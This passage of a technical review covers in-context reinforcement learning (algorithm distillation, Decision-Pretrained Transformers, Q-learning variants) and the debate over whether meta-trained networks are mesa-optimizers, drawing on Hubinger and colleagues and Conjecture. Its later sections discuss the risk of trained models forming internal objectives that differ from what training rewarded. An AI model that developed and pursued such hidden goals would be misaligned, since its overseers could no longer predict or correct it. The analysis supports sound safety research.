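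The source algorithm was trained for return on a single task, with a discount factor of 0.99 in the grid worlds and 0.9 in the maze. The transformer's outer objective is accurate prediction. Its return rises at test, but this improvement is a property of its behavior that training neither measured nor rewarded.

Whether the transformer gets better or worse across episodes depends entirely on the data. If Laskin and colleagues had recorded an algorithm that learns to avoid the goal, the same loss would have trained a transformer whose return falls from one episode to the next. The loss also trains the transformer to copy the source algorithm's faults. RL² training penalizes a network for exploring too long, because the network then collects fewer coins, whereas a transformer that accurately copies a wasteful explorer achieves the lowest possible distillation loss.

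### Dark rooms and a water maze

Laskin and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can't identify from its observations alone. Dark Room is a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent starts in the center, sees only its own coordinates, and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is on the goal. Each episode lasts 20 steps. A harder version has a 17-by-17 grid and gives the reward only once.

In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, and it gets a single reward of 1 for each. Each can be on any of the 81 squares, so there are $81^2=6{,}561$ possible tasks. The transformer was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. In Watermaze, the agent must use first-person images to find a hidden platform in a 3D world. The platform can be anywhere, and color patterns on the walls serve as landmarks.

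The researchers collected 2,000 histories for the grid worlds and 4,000 for Watermaze. They compared the transformer with RL² networks trained for a billion steps, which they treated as a rough upper bound because RL² can interact with the environment during training. The transformer's return rose within the trial in every environment. The transformer matched the final performance of RL² in the grid worlds and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. It became nearly optimal in Key-to-Door, where most of the test tasks were absent from its training data. It also performed well on a bandit whose good arms moved from odd to even positions after training. The source algorithm reached a slightly higher final return, but it needed a separate network for every task.

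Laskin and colleagues tested whether the transformer needed examples of learning in its data by training the same architecture, with equally long contexts, on expert play alone. Its return stayed flat or fell in both Dark Rooms and in Watermaze. They attribute this to the lack of searching in the recordings, since an expert already knows where the goal is, while an agent on a new task must first find it. The expert-only version improved slightly in Key-to-Door, because episodes there start at random positions and the agent sometimes started near the key.

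The context also has to be long enough to show how the policy is changing, since a shorter one shows only the current policy. In one of the grid worlds, the first signs of learning appeared when the context was about one episode long, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes.

The number of training tasks also mattered. Transformers trained on 1, 9 or 18 Key-to-Door tasks didn't improve on new ones. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved somewhat over 300 episodes, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best. With 18 tasks, a network can presumably predict the actions well by memorizing 18 pairs of locations, so learning anything more general would barely reduce the loss.

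### Why the copy learns faster than the original

The transformer needed far fewer episodes to learn a new task than the source algorithm it was trained to imitate, mostly because of how the researchers recorded that algorithm's learning.

In the grid worlds, the source algorithm ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel, all training one shared network. For each episode that one copy played, the network learned from about 100. Laskin and colleagues saved each copy's history separately, so a single history shows up to 100 times as much improvement per episode as the algorithm made when episodes from all copies are counted, and the transformer learned to improve at the rate shown in these histories.

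They confirmed this with a single-agent source, which played 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 tasks. They kept every tenth episode, leaving histories of 200 episodes. If the source's success rate rose by one percentage point every ten episodes, the shortened history would show a rise of one point per episode. The transformer trained on these histories again learned much faster than its source.

The gain applies only to the new task. The single-agent source had to play about four million episodes before the transformer could be trained. The transformer also begins each new task with what it has learned about the family of tasks, while the source begins with random weights.

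### A rule that might be enough

Some readers took the result as evidence that the transformer had become a mesa-optimizer. Soon after the paper appeared, a critic objected that a much simpler rule would explain it. Dark Room's tasks differ only in the position of the goal, which never moves during a trial, so a single rewarded episode in the context contains all the information the agent needs. The agent could go to where the last rewarded episode ended, or wander more or less at random if the context contains none. This rule requires no planning and no weighing of exploration against exploitation. The critic suspected that the transformer had learned roughly this rule, plus a tendency to play badly when its context looks like a bad player's early training.

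The critic also argued that the expert-only version failed because every episode in expert recordings ends in a reward, so the reward carries no information and the transformer can't learn to respond differently to a 0. It would probably pick a goal position it knew from training and keep walking there. Consistent with this, Laskin and colleagues found that when they filled the context with episodes from a partly trained agent, the expert-only version roughly maintained that agent's level. It seems to have learned to imitate the agent in its context. On a new task, that agent is the transformer itself, so it would treat its own first walk to the wrong square as an expert's walk to the goal and repeat it.

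One reply to the objection was that Watermaze is a fairly large environment with image inputs. The critic answered that the rule works there too, because the platform also stays in the same place. This seems right, although the rule is harder to follow when the agent has to recognize places from images. Key-to-Door needs a longer version of the rule, in which the agent goes first to where it got the first reward and then to where it got the second. The agent has to learn the rule in each environment, but the rule never has to become a general learning algorithm.

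Another commenter found neither reading surprising, because they thought a model trained to predict agents could easily imitate a crude learning algorithm. A third asked why the transformer did not perform worse, since a faithful copy of a whole training run should play badly for a long time. The parallel recordings partly explain why it didn't, and the commenter suggested that repeating a good episode may be easier to learn than imitating a bad player.

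The learning curves do not settle the dispute, because Laskin and colleagues averaged them over 100 runs. If every run jumped from random to near-perfect play after its first reward, but at a different time, the average would still rise smoothly. The experiment with filled contexts is more informative. Episodes from a half-trained agent already include visits to the goal, so a transformer following the simple rule would go straight there. Instead, the transformer took time to become nearly optimal, and it took longer when the play in its context was worse.

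This fits the rule only with the critic's refinement. But a network that judges how good recent play was and then plays somewhat better is doing what Laskin and colleagues said it does, at least for this family of tasks. How general the procedure is remains in dispute. The critic would have accepted it as strong evidence if a transformer trained only on Dark Room had then learned, in context, to collect keys and open boxes, but Laskin and colleagues did not test that kind of transfer.

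Later theory shows that a transformer can do more than follow such a rule. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) construct weights that make a simplified transformer block perform the updates of two standard learning algorithms, SARSA and actor-critic, on the data in its context. They also prove that training the block to mimic a teacher leads to such weights if training starts close enough to them and the tasks are rich enough. Transformers they trained on small random decision problems ended up with this structure. The stronger reading of algorithm distillation is therefore possible, but the networks of Laskin and colleagues were larger and had much narrower tasks, on which a shortcut predicts the recorded actions about as well as a general algorithm. Run and Ding accordingly call the distribution of histories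 the critical design variable.

### Predicting the best action instead

Keeping only every tenth episode speeds up the copy because the transformer has to predict play from further ahead. At the extreme, it would have to predict the best possible action from whatever data it has. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to do this and called it a *Decision-Pretrained Transformer*, or DPT. It receives a set $D$ of recorded steps from one task, which may come from random play, and a state $s$. It then has to predict $a^\star$, the optimal action in that state. The loss is

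$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j}\log P_\theta\left(a^\star\mid s,D_j\right)\right]$$

where $D_j$ contains the first $j$ steps of $D$. In a bandit the label $a^\star$ is easy to supply, because the training program knows the payout rates.

The label depends on the task, but the network sees only the data. Its best prediction is therefore an average over all the tasks $M$ that the data leave open:

$$P(a\mid s,D)=\sum_M p(M\mid D)\,\pi^\star_M(a\mid s)$$

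Here $\pi^\star_M$ is the optimal policy for task $M$. Drawing an action from this mixture has the same effect as drawing a task from the posterior and taking the best action for that task. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes a trained DPT this way. The method is called *posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling in a bandit problem. Ortega and colleagues had earlier reached the same conclusion for a network that learns to predict an expert's actions.

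Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence under assumptions that include a perfect fit to the training distribution. For tasks with several steps, the proof also requires a change to the method. If a network in a dark room sampled a new guess about the goal at every step, it might move left, then right, then left again. In the modified version, the network also receives its earlier choices in the episode as input, so it can keep the same guess. The experiments used the original version, which Lee and colleagues describe as an approximation.

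The safe-arm bandit from the previous section shows how this objective affects exploration. The safe arm pays 0.6 coins, and the other arm pays one coin with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the task. The uncertain arm is better in half of all tasks, so an ideal DPT pulls it half the time at first, then 90% of the time after it wins once or 10% after it loses once. This exploration comes only from uncertainty about which arm is better, because the training objective doesn't include the coins that exploring loses or gains. The number of pulls left therefore makes no difference. Even on the last pull, an ideal DPT that hasn't tried the uncertain arm picks it half the time, which loses an average of 0.05 coins compared with always picking the safe arm.

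In practice, DPT matched UCB and Thompson sampling on five-armed bandits, although it was not trained to explore. In another experiment, the arms' rewards depended on a few hidden features. The training data came from Thompson sampling, which ignored this structure, but DPT learned to use it and did nearly as well as an algorithm that was given the features. Algorithm distillation can improve on its source only by learning faster, because it uses the source's actions as labels, whereas DPT uses the recorded actions only as evidence about the task. Lee and colleagues show that in theory it makes no difference to DPT which algorithm collected the data, as long as that algorithm chose its actions without hidden information about the task and could have produced the same range of data.

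They also compared the two methods on a 10-by-10 Dark Room with 20 new goals. When the context held random play with an average return of 1.1, DPT reached an average return of 61.5. If the data included a step onto the goal, DPT went straight there, consistent with the critic's rule. Algorithm distillation did worse with random data, and Lee and colleagues point out that it learns to play better than its context, but not necessarily optimally. Its weaker result is further evidence against the simplest form of the critic's rule, since a network that had learned to go wherever a reward had appeared should have done about as well as DPT. Without any initial data, DPT solved the tasks faster than algorithm distillation and ended with a higher return than RL², which had been trained to adapt within four episodes.

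DPT's drawback is that someone has to know the optimal actions. Lee and colleagues relaxed this requirement by training an ordinary agent on each of 80 tasks, then using its final policy for the labels and its earlier play for the data. The resulting DPT did about as well as the original and still beat algorithm distillation. Both methods used the same recordings, so the difference in performance comes from what the transformer had to predict.

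*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) covers DPT in a general framework where one algorithm collects the data in the context and another supplies the actions to predict. Algorithm distillation is the case where the same learner does both.

### Putting reward back into the loss

Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, kept the transformer and the recorded histories but replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. Their networks estimate $Q(c,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in context $c$, and choose the action with the highest estimate. In its simplest form, the loss for one recorded step is

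$$\left(r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(c_{t+1},a')-Q(c_t,a_t)\right)^2$$

The reward $r_t$ now appears in the loss as well as in the context. The recorded action only determines which value estimate the update corrects. If that action was poor, the network learns that it has low value instead of learning to repeat it.

A network trained on fixed recordings can't try an action to check its estimate, and taking the maximum favors whichever action it overestimates most. Tarasov and colleagues therefore tested plain Q-learning (DQN) and two methods designed for recorded data. One of these, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adjusts the estimates to favor the recorded actions. The researchers describe their version of CQL as a cross between DQN and algorithm distillation.

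Across all the grid-world datasets, CQL, whose loss is partly imitation, improved the score on new tasks the most, by 28.8% over algorithm distillation. IQL, the other specialized method, improved it by 23.7%, and DQN by 16.6%. The score is the area under the curve of returns over 100 test episodes, relative to an expert's. The researchers tuned algorithm distillation more thoroughly than its competitors, so the comparison may understate the gains.

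The differences were largest when the recordings were poor. When the data came only from the first third of each history, algorithm distillation never scored above 0.4, and DQN did best. With data from the last third, algorithm distillation was competitive. When the researchers shuffled the episodes, which removes the improvement that algorithm distillation is meant to copy, the reward-based methods did better in all but one comparison. In XLand-MiniGrid, a harder grid world with many sets of rules, the reward-based methods averaged final returns of 0.39 to 0.45, compared with 0.21 for algorithm distillation. In an earlier study, algorithm distillation needed 100 times as much data to reach about 0.4.

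A reward-based loss does not always help. In simulated robot control, where actions are continuous, the methods that protected against untested actions did better than algorithm distillation, but a method without this protection did worse.

One of their experiments comes close to the kind of test the critic had asked for. They recorded each history in one of two versions of a 19-by-19 Dark Room, in which the same commands had different effects, such as moving the agent in opposite directions. They then tested the networks in a room that followed one set of rules in one half and the other set in the other half. A general learner should notice when its commands start to work differently. All the methods did worse there than in a uniform room, with a larger drop in one half than in the other. The reward-based networks still did better than algorithm distillation, but changing the loss had not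 made any of them a general learner.

Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit makes the objectives' effects easy to compare. Arm 11 gives very little reward but reveals which of the other arms gives a reward of 5. The table shows our calculations for five-pull trials, assuming each network fits its objective perfectly.

| What the outer loop trains for | Play on a new bandit | Average total reward |
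|---|---|---|
| Return over the whole trial (RL²) | Arm 11 first, then the arm that pays 5 | 20.55 |
| Predicting the actions of UCB (algorithm distillation) | A different arm on every pull | 6.6 |
| Predicting the best arm (DPT) | The first ten arms one by one, until it finds the 5 | 11 |
| Estimating reward from the next pull only | The same search | 11 |
| Estimating reward from all remaining pulls | Arm 11 first, then the arm that pays 5 | 20.55 |

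The figure for algorithm distillation assumes that UCB first tries the arms in random order. DPT never pulls arm 11, for the same reason that Thompson sampling doesn't. The last two rows both use reward-based losses, but differ in whether the estimates continue past the end of an episode, which in a bandit is a single pull. Even the last objective depends on its data, since a network can learn the value of arm 11 only from recordings in which someone pulled it and then used the clue.

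### The method in 2026

Researchers still use algorithm distillation, often as a baseline for new methods. Its main practical problem, which Laskin and colleagues named in their conclusion, is that a context of several episodes becomes very long when the episodes are long. The computation a standard transformer needs grows with the square of the context length, and Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, say that this had limited earlier experiments to simple environments with short episodes. They replace the transformer with Mamba, an architecture that needs less computation for long sequences. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, keep the transformer but add a second one that compresses older experience into a fixed number of memory entries. Their system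 matches the final performance of standard algorithm distillation with a much smaller context.

The critic of the original experiments had raised the same limit, arguing that an agent in a large environment with random outcomes cannot work out the rules if its observations keep dropping out of memory. When asked later whether longer context windows had changed this view, the critic still expected in-context learning to contribute very little compared with ordinary training.

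Other work changes the learning histories used for training. Run and Ding list *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) among several methods for making improvement within the context easier to learn. They warn against simply filtering out episodes with low returns. If tasks can change partway through a trial, some of those episodes contain the moment when old experience stopped being valid, and a transformer trained without such moments has no example of how to respond to them.

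*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the method to problems with safety constraints. Other work builds on DPT, including *Vintix II* (2026), which presents DPT as a scalable method.

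## Whether the inner learner is a mesa-optimizer

Some readers called the algorithm distillation transformer a mesa-optimizer, and others had earlier made the same claim about the bandit networks. The argument is short:

1. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that searches internally through options for those that score high on an objective represented inside it.
2. A meta-trained network runs a reinforcement learning algorithm in its activations.
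3. A reinforcement learning algorithm is an optimizer.
4. So a meta-trained network is a mesa-optimizer.

The term "reinforcement learning algorithm" is ambiguous. It can mean any procedure that earns more reward as its history grows. Meta-trained networks run such procedures, but they don't have to search for anything to do so. The term can also mean a procedure that compares options by a represented objective, which would be an optimizer by definition. A network's rising scores don't show that it runs this second kind of procedure.

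Hubinger and colleagues expected that any given model would be hard to classify, because researchers can see little of what happens inside neural networks and "optimizer" has no precise general definition.

### Meta-learning in the 2019 framework

Hubinger and colleagues set meta-optimization aside because its task is itself optimization. But in their discussion of related work, they say that researchers can also do meta-learning by using mesa-optimization, and they give RL² and Wang and colleagues' network as examples. They call this research "the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research".

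The two statements are compatible. A network trained to tune another network's learning has optimization as its task. A bandit network's task is to collect coins, and if it searches internally, it does so because searching helps with that task. Excluding meta-optimization therefore doesn't rule out RL² as a mesa-optimizer, although describing RL² as "closest" is a weaker claim than calling it one.

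The framework also includes an argument that varied tasks favor internal search. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can supply $P$ bits of optimization, where one bit cuts the set of remaining policies in half. Producing a network that can do $x$ bits of search on its own costs $f(x)$ bits of training, and the rest goes into tuning the network for each of the $N$ tasks. The total optimization applied to one task is then

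$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

This is largest where $f'(x)=N$, so adding internal search helps until one more bit of it takes $N$ bits of training. As a made-up example, let $P=10{,}000$ and $f(x)=x^2$. With two kinds of task, the best network does 1 bit of search and gets about 5,000 bits of tuning per task. With 100 kinds, it does 50 bits of search and gets 75 bits of tuning per task.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and one of them fails for bandits. Two bandits with different payout rates may have different best arms, but the same policy of counting payouts and comparing the arms works for both. Training on endless new bandits therefore doesn't favor search in the way the model describes. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules give perfect play, so training need not produce a searcher. Mazes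 and AdA's simulated worlds are better candidates for producing one, since a good route through one maze is useless in another.

### The dispute of 2020

In 2020 an online post presented Wang and colleagues' result as a learning algorithm that had emerged spontaneously inside a network. Some readers took the result as evidence that mesa-optimization is likely and hard to avoid.

A critic replied that anyone who had worked out the best policy for a bandit would have predicted the result, because that policy has to depend on past payouts and reinforcement learning usually finds a nearly optimal policy for a simple problem. The critic saw no difference in principle between a bandit network's use of earlier rewards and a Pong network's use of the ball's position to decide where to move the paddle.

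The critic accepted that the network had learned a learning algorithm, but objected to treating this as evidence of a search algorithm in the weights. Training might have stored good behavior without any search, and the network's play on bandit problems would look the same either way. A researcher who helped develop the 2019 mesa-optimization framework agreed that the result wasn't new evidence about the internal structure of models.

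Another commenter suggested a rule that could be enough: nine times out of ten, choose the option that led to the highest reward in the last ten steps, and otherwise choose at random. This rule is too crude to explain how the network plays the eleven-armed bandit, but that doesn't show that the network searches, because a better rule might not involve search either.

The post's author gave three reasons for defending the stronger reading. The researchers knew reinforcement learning well and still described the network as running a second, separate algorithm. They had also run an experiment designed to tell planning from habit, and its results suggested planning. The author also found it hard to imagine how the maze agent of Duan and colleagues could find its target quickly and reliably without doing something that could reasonably be called searching.

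Researchers' description of the inner learner is weak evidence about its mechanism. The maze example conflates two kinds of search. The agent searches the maze by walking around in it, which a person could do without planning by keeping one hand on the wall. To be a mesa-optimizer, the network must search internally through possible actions or plans, and walking around the maze doesn't show that it does.

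The author half-jokingly claimed to see search almost everywhere. The critic answered that, on such a broad view, any generally intelligent agent would be a mesa-optimizer by definition, because general intelligence includes the ability to learn quickly. Asking how likely training is to produce mesa-optimizers would then be the same as asking how likely it is to produce general intelligence, and bandit experiments would have no special bearing on the answer.

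### Search and control

A later contribution to the dispute divided mesa-optimizers into two types. In *mesa-search*, the trained model considers options and selects among them, as the 2019 definition requires. In *mesa-control*, the model steers toward some outcome by responding directly to its situation, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room without comparing alternatives or predicting the result.

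The writer who drew the distinction thought the bandit networks were evidence against treating mesa-control as less dangerous, even though a simple controller like a thermostat can't devise a strategy. A network that runs a reinforcement learning algorithm in its activations could adapt to new situations and behave in clever, unexpected ways without anything resembling search. Another participant doubted that the distinction matters much in practice, since a system built only from control-like parts might approximate the results of search quite well.

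The same writer distinguished learning a task from recognizing it. In a place where rain becomes more likely the longer it has lasted, the rain forecasts of a model with fixed weights get better as a wet spell goes on. This looks like learning from examples, but the model has only stored one fact about the local weather. If the patterns keep changing, a good predictor has to handle more and more of them, and at some point a general learning procedure may be easier to store than a list of patterns. The writer had no idea where the bandit networks fell on this spectrum between recognizing and learning.

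### A player that only counts

The definition is hard to apply even to a simple bandit player. The game has two arms and 20 pulls, as in the experiments of Mikulik and colleagues, and all payout rates are equally likely at the start.

One way to play optimally is to look ahead. Before each pull, the player works through both arms, both outcomes, the best next pull after each outcome, and so on to the end of the game, then takes the arm with the higher expected total. A naive search from the first pull goes through $4^{20}$ sequences, about a trillion. But the best choice depends only on the counts of payouts and misses on each arm, and just 8,855 combinations of counts can occur before one of the 20 pulls. A programmer could therefore compute the best arm for each combination in advance and give the player a table of answers.

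A third design keeps the counts, uses a formula to turn each arm's counts into a number, and pulls the arm with the higher number. The "Bayes-optimal" agent in Mikulik and colleagues' bandit experiments works this way, using precomputed Gittins indices because the full look-ahead is impractical.

| Player | Before each pull | Internal search | Represented objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | Works out the expected future coins for each arm | Yes | Yes, total coins |
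| Table | Looks up the current counts | No | No |
| Formula | Computes one number per arm and takes the higher | Only a comparison of two numbers | Unclear |

If the look-ahead player and the table player break ties the same way, they make the same choice in every possible situation. They have the same behavioral objective and earn the same coins, so an outer loop that counts only coins can't favor one over the other, even though only the look-ahead player fits the definition of an optimizer.

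The formula player is harder to classify. It literally fits the definition, because it selects the output that scores highest on a quantity it has computed. But an image classifier does the same with labels, and Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers don't generally perform optimization, so picking the highest of a few final scores can't be enough. The formula player never considers what might follow from a pull, because whoever derived the formula did that work beforehand. One participant in the 2020 dispute compared meta-training to compiling a program, since it works out a good learning strategy in advance and loads the result into the network.

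The players differ in how a programmer could change their goals. The look-ahead player stores the value of a coin in one place, and changing it from 1 to −1 would make the player avoid coins as skillfully as it used to collect them. The table has no such place, so the programmer would have to replace its entries one by one. The formula player falls in between, because its formula mixes the goal with a method for reaching it. If it were told to take the lower number, it would avoid coins, but clumsily. Its numbers include a bonus for arms it knows little about, so it would avoid unfamiliar arms even when one of them might pay less than any other.

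This suggests a working test for whether a trained network represents an objective. Researchers should be able to change some part of the network so that it switches from competently pursuing one thing to competently pursuing another. The test is stricter than the wording of the 2019 definition, but it doesn't require deciding how much comparison counts as a search.

### Why the network has to do the learning

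Participants in the 2020 discussions also asked why training would build a second learning algorithm inside a network when the outer loop already runs one. One proposed answer was that the outer loop can learn from an action only after the network has taken it. If every efficient way of playing well involves some operation before the next pull, such as combining all the payouts so far, the network has to perform that operation itself, because gradient descent adjusts the weights too late.

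An objector pointed out that a training program could update the weights after every pull, so the first payout could influence the second pull through the weights. Timing alone would then not explain why the learning ends up in the activations. The objector suggested instead that gradient descent moves through weight space in small local steps, and that this space may not be arranged so that a few steps take a network from one belief about the arms to another. A recurrent network can arrange its own memory so that a single payout moves it directly to the right state.

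In Wang and colleagues' bandits, the weights stayed the same during the 100 pulls of a trial, so the timing argument applies fully there. But the operation the network has to perform could be as simple as adding one to a count. The argument's proponent said they were using "learning" in a deliberately broad sense, and the critic concluded that the two of them were making the same point. The timing argument supports the claim that meta-trained networks run some procedure for learning from reward, but it leaves open whether they search.

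Conjecture argued in 2023 that reinforcement learning normally produces inner learning of this kind, because ordinary training already meets the four conditions Conjecture gives for RL² (a memory, varied tasks, and observations that correlate with past actions and with reward). Even an agent without a memory can learn to use its surroundings as one, and Conjecture argues that nearly any environment provides varied tasks. A single maze does so if the agent starts from random positions, or if its random choices lead it to the same corridor by different paths.

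Conjecture concedes that this last step is somewhat pedantic, but the argument depends heavily on it. An agent that always sees its position in one fixed maze can solve it with a stored move for each position, wherever it starts, so it never has to find out which task it is in. The usual conditions make inner learning possible, but necessary only if the right action depends on something the agent has to discover.

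Conjecture also says that the worry is learned planning rather than RL² itself. Its main reason to expect planning is a formula from Ortega and colleagues that averages the best actions for all possible tasks, weighted by each task's posterior probability. An agent could approximate this average by imagining a few likely tasks, working out the best action in each, and weighing the results, which would look a lot like planning.

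However, this formula describes posterior sampling, which a network learns by predicting an expert's actions, not by training on return. In the eleven-armed bandit, posterior sampling never pulls the informative arm, but Wang and colleagues' return-trained network pulled it first. The best return-trained agent follows a look-ahead calculation, which resembles planning even more closely, so the correction doesn't hurt Conjecture's case. Conjecture itself raises the weak point in that case, which is that a network could learn heuristics that produce the right answer all at once, as the table player does. It calls its evidence for learned planning only a weak indication.

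### The two-step task

The experiment cited in the post as evidence of planning comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to distinguish two ways of making decisions. A *model-free* system stores how well each action has worked out, while a *model-based* system looks ahead using its knowledge of where actions lead.

In Wang and colleagues' version, each trial consists of ten episodes, and each episode has two steps. The agent first chooses between two actions, left and right. Left leads to state X 75% of the time and to state Y otherwise, and right does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The state with the higher chance of reward changes from trial to trial, but the effects of left and right never change.

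An agent that repeats rewarded actions and one that looks ahead choose differently when an action has its less likely effect. Suppose an agent goes left, ends up in Y, and gets a reward. If it repeats rewarded actions, it will go left again. But Y is now 90% likely to be the good state, so its expected reward is 0.82 and X's is 0.18. Going right has an expected reward of $0.75\times0.82+0.25\times0.18=0.66$, compared with 0.34 for going left, so an agent that looks ahead should go right.

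| After going left | Repeating what worked | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Reached X, reward | Left again | Left again |
| Reached X, no reward | Switch to right | Switch to right |
| Reached Y, reward | Left again | Switch to right |
| Reached Y, no reward | Switch to right | Left again |

The trained network's choices followed the pattern in the last column, even though the outer loop was a model-free algorithm. Wang and colleagues call this surprising under the standard interpretation in neuroscience. The result shows that the inner learner can work quite differently from the algorithm that trained it.

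The network's behavior on this task doesn't show that it looks ahead, because a player with a single counter would behave the same way. The player adds one for every reward in state X and every miss in state Y, and subtracts one for every reward in Y and every miss in X. The player goes left if the total is positive and right if it is negative. Each outcome multiplies or divides the odds that X is the good state by nine, so the total contains all the evidence. The player also gains nothing by exploring, since a visit to X reveals exactly as much as a visit to Y. The counter is therefore Bayes-optimal for this task, even though the player never considers where its actions lead. The outer loop can build the link between left and X into the weights because that link is the same in every trial.

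Wang and colleagues similarly note that a model-free system can produce the same pattern if it represents the state of the task in a suitable way, and that their network may well work like this. They also point to an earlier study in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes came to approximate dynamic programming, a method that works out the value of each position from the values of its neighbors. This result suggests that more varied tasks might produce more explicit planning. In the two-step task, one could train a network on trials in which the effects of left and right also vary. A player using the counter described above would then fail, although one with a more elaborate set of counters could still succeed.

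### An update rule that adapts

Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments says more about the inner learner's update rule. The payout rates of two arms changed during each trial, slowly in some trials and quickly in others, and the network could tell which kind of trial it was in only from its rewards. A common model of learning in such a task is

$$V\leftarrow V+\alpha\,(r-V)$$

where $V$ is the estimated value of an arm, $r$ the latest reward and $\alpha$ the learning rate. If the estimate is 0.5 and the arm pays a coin, a learning rate of 0.5 raises it to 0.75, and a rate of 0.1 raises it only to 0.55. A high rate suits arms that change often, because old payouts quickly become irrelevant.

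The network had lower regret than a learner that used this rule with the best fixed rate, which was 0.5. To see how, Wang and colleagues fitted the rule to the network's choices in blocks of ten trials of the same kind. Letting the learning rate differ between blocks improved the fit, even after a penalty for the extra parameters, and the fitted rates were higher when the arms changed quickly. The same analysis of the fixed-rate learner found no benefit from letting the rate vary, so the differences weren't just a product of the method.

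The weights were frozen, so the outer loop's own learning rate played no part in this. The network had acquired a procedure that learns from reward and adjusts how fast it learns. The fit was imperfect, though, and improved when Wang and colleagues allowed for some choices that the estimated values didn't explain, so the network's real algorithm is probably not this rule. Even if it were, a rule of this type specifies only how an estimate changes after a reward, not whether the network compares possible plans or whether anything inside it represents more coins as the goal.

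### What the comparison with optimal agents can establish

These experiments infer an algorithm from behavior. Mikulik and colleagues examined the memory itself, using the idea of *simulation* from theoretical computer science. Machine A simulates machine B if B's states can be mapped to A's so that, after the same inputs, B's state maps to the state A is in and both machines produce the same output. Two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

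In the bandit tasks, the networks' memory consisted of 512 numbers. The researchers compressed these to as many dimensions as the optimal agent's statistics have, which kept 90% to 97% of the variation. They then trained a translator on 500 trials and tested it on 500 others. Untrained networks' memories also translated well, which was already a reason for caution. The compression gives another reason, because it kept 94% to 98% of the variation in untrained networks.

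But even perfect simulation in both directions would not have shown that the networks search. The optimal agent in the comparison keeps counts and looks up precomputed indices, so an equivalent network would do the same. The experiment is about the evidence the networks track for each arm and whether they use it to make good choices. It wasn't designed to find a represented objective.

The networks trained only on 20-step trials, but they continued to play well for 30 steps in the examples that Mikulik and colleagues show. This is evidence against the most literal version of the table player, because a table of answers for 20 pulls has no entries for the 21st. The networks seem to have learned something that extends a little beyond their training, such as a smooth function of the counts.

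### An algorithm that researchers can read off the weights

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, identified an inner algorithm exactly by simplifying both the network and the task. Their transformer has to estimate the value of a given state, meaning the discounted reward that will follow it on average, and doesn't choose actions. Its input is a record of states and rewards produced by some fixed policy.

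The standard method for this is *temporal difference learning*, or TD. It corrects the value of each state by comparing it with the reward that came next plus the estimated value of the following state. If $\phi_j$ is a list of numbers that describes the $j$-th state, and the estimated value is $w^\top\phi_j$, then a simplified form of the update over a record of $n$ steps is

$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j}\left(r_{j+1}+\gamma\,w^\top\phi_{j+1}-w^\top\phi_j\right)\phi_j$$

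Wang, Blaser and colleagues constructed weights for which each layer of the transformer performs one such update. For example, suppose a corridor runs from A to B to C, with a reward of 1 on leaving C and a discount factor of 0.9. If every update moves the estimates all the way to their targets, the first layer sets the value of C to 1, the second sets B to 0.9, and the third sets A to 0.81. Information about the reward travels back one state per layer, while the weights stay fixed.

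They tested a 15-layer transformer on 300 randomly generated tasks with different states, rewards and policies. Its average error fell as the record grew longer, although it used the same weights for every task. When they trained transformers to give good value estimates, the weights converged to those that implement TD, even though the training didn't require any particular method. Their theory partly explains this. They prove for a single layer that if the weights start in a certain set that implements TD, training keeps them in that set, but they don't prove that training always reaches it.

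The researchers can match the transformer's layers to the steps of a known method, which is much better evidence of a learning algorithm inside the network than rising scores are. It is still only evidence of an update rule. The transformer uses rewards to correct its predictions, but it has no actions to choose, so it can't pursue a high reward or anything else in its environment.

It is also unclear whether TD counts as optimization in the 2019 sense. Hubinger and colleagues call learning algorithms optimizers because they search through possible parameters and improve them according to some objective. TD does adjust parameters, here the estimate $w$ that the layers build up. But it isn't gradient descent, because it treats the value of the next state as a fixed target even though that value also depends on $w$. A related method, residual gradient, accounts for this dependence. The same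 transformers could have implemented that method, but training consistently led to TD. So one can know an inner learning algorithm in full and still not find an objective function that it explicitly climbs or descends.

The constructions by Liang and Lai come closer to the systems in dispute, because SARSA and actor-critic are methods for choosing actions. An actor-critic method adjusts a policy in the direction that should raise expected return. A transformer that performed these updates on its context would be searching through policies, in the loose sense that ordinary training searches through weights. But as in the formula player, the goal of higher return would be built into the form of the update. Researchers would still have to show that they could change that goal separately.

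### Plans inside a model-free agent

The clearest case of internal search comes from an agent that isn't a meta-learner in the sense of RL². *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (2025) examines an agent, introduced in 2019, that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its designers trained its recurrent network with a model-free algorithm and gave it no planning procedure. Conjecture had wanted a study of this kind because earlier signs of planning in such agents were only behavioral.

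The researchers first trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a given concept from a network's activations, to look for concepts that a planner would need. They then traced how the agent's plans formed. Finally, they intervened on the activations and found that the plans affected what the agent did. This addresses the concern that a probe can find information a network doesn't use, as when Mikulik and colleagues found readable information in the memories of untrained networks.

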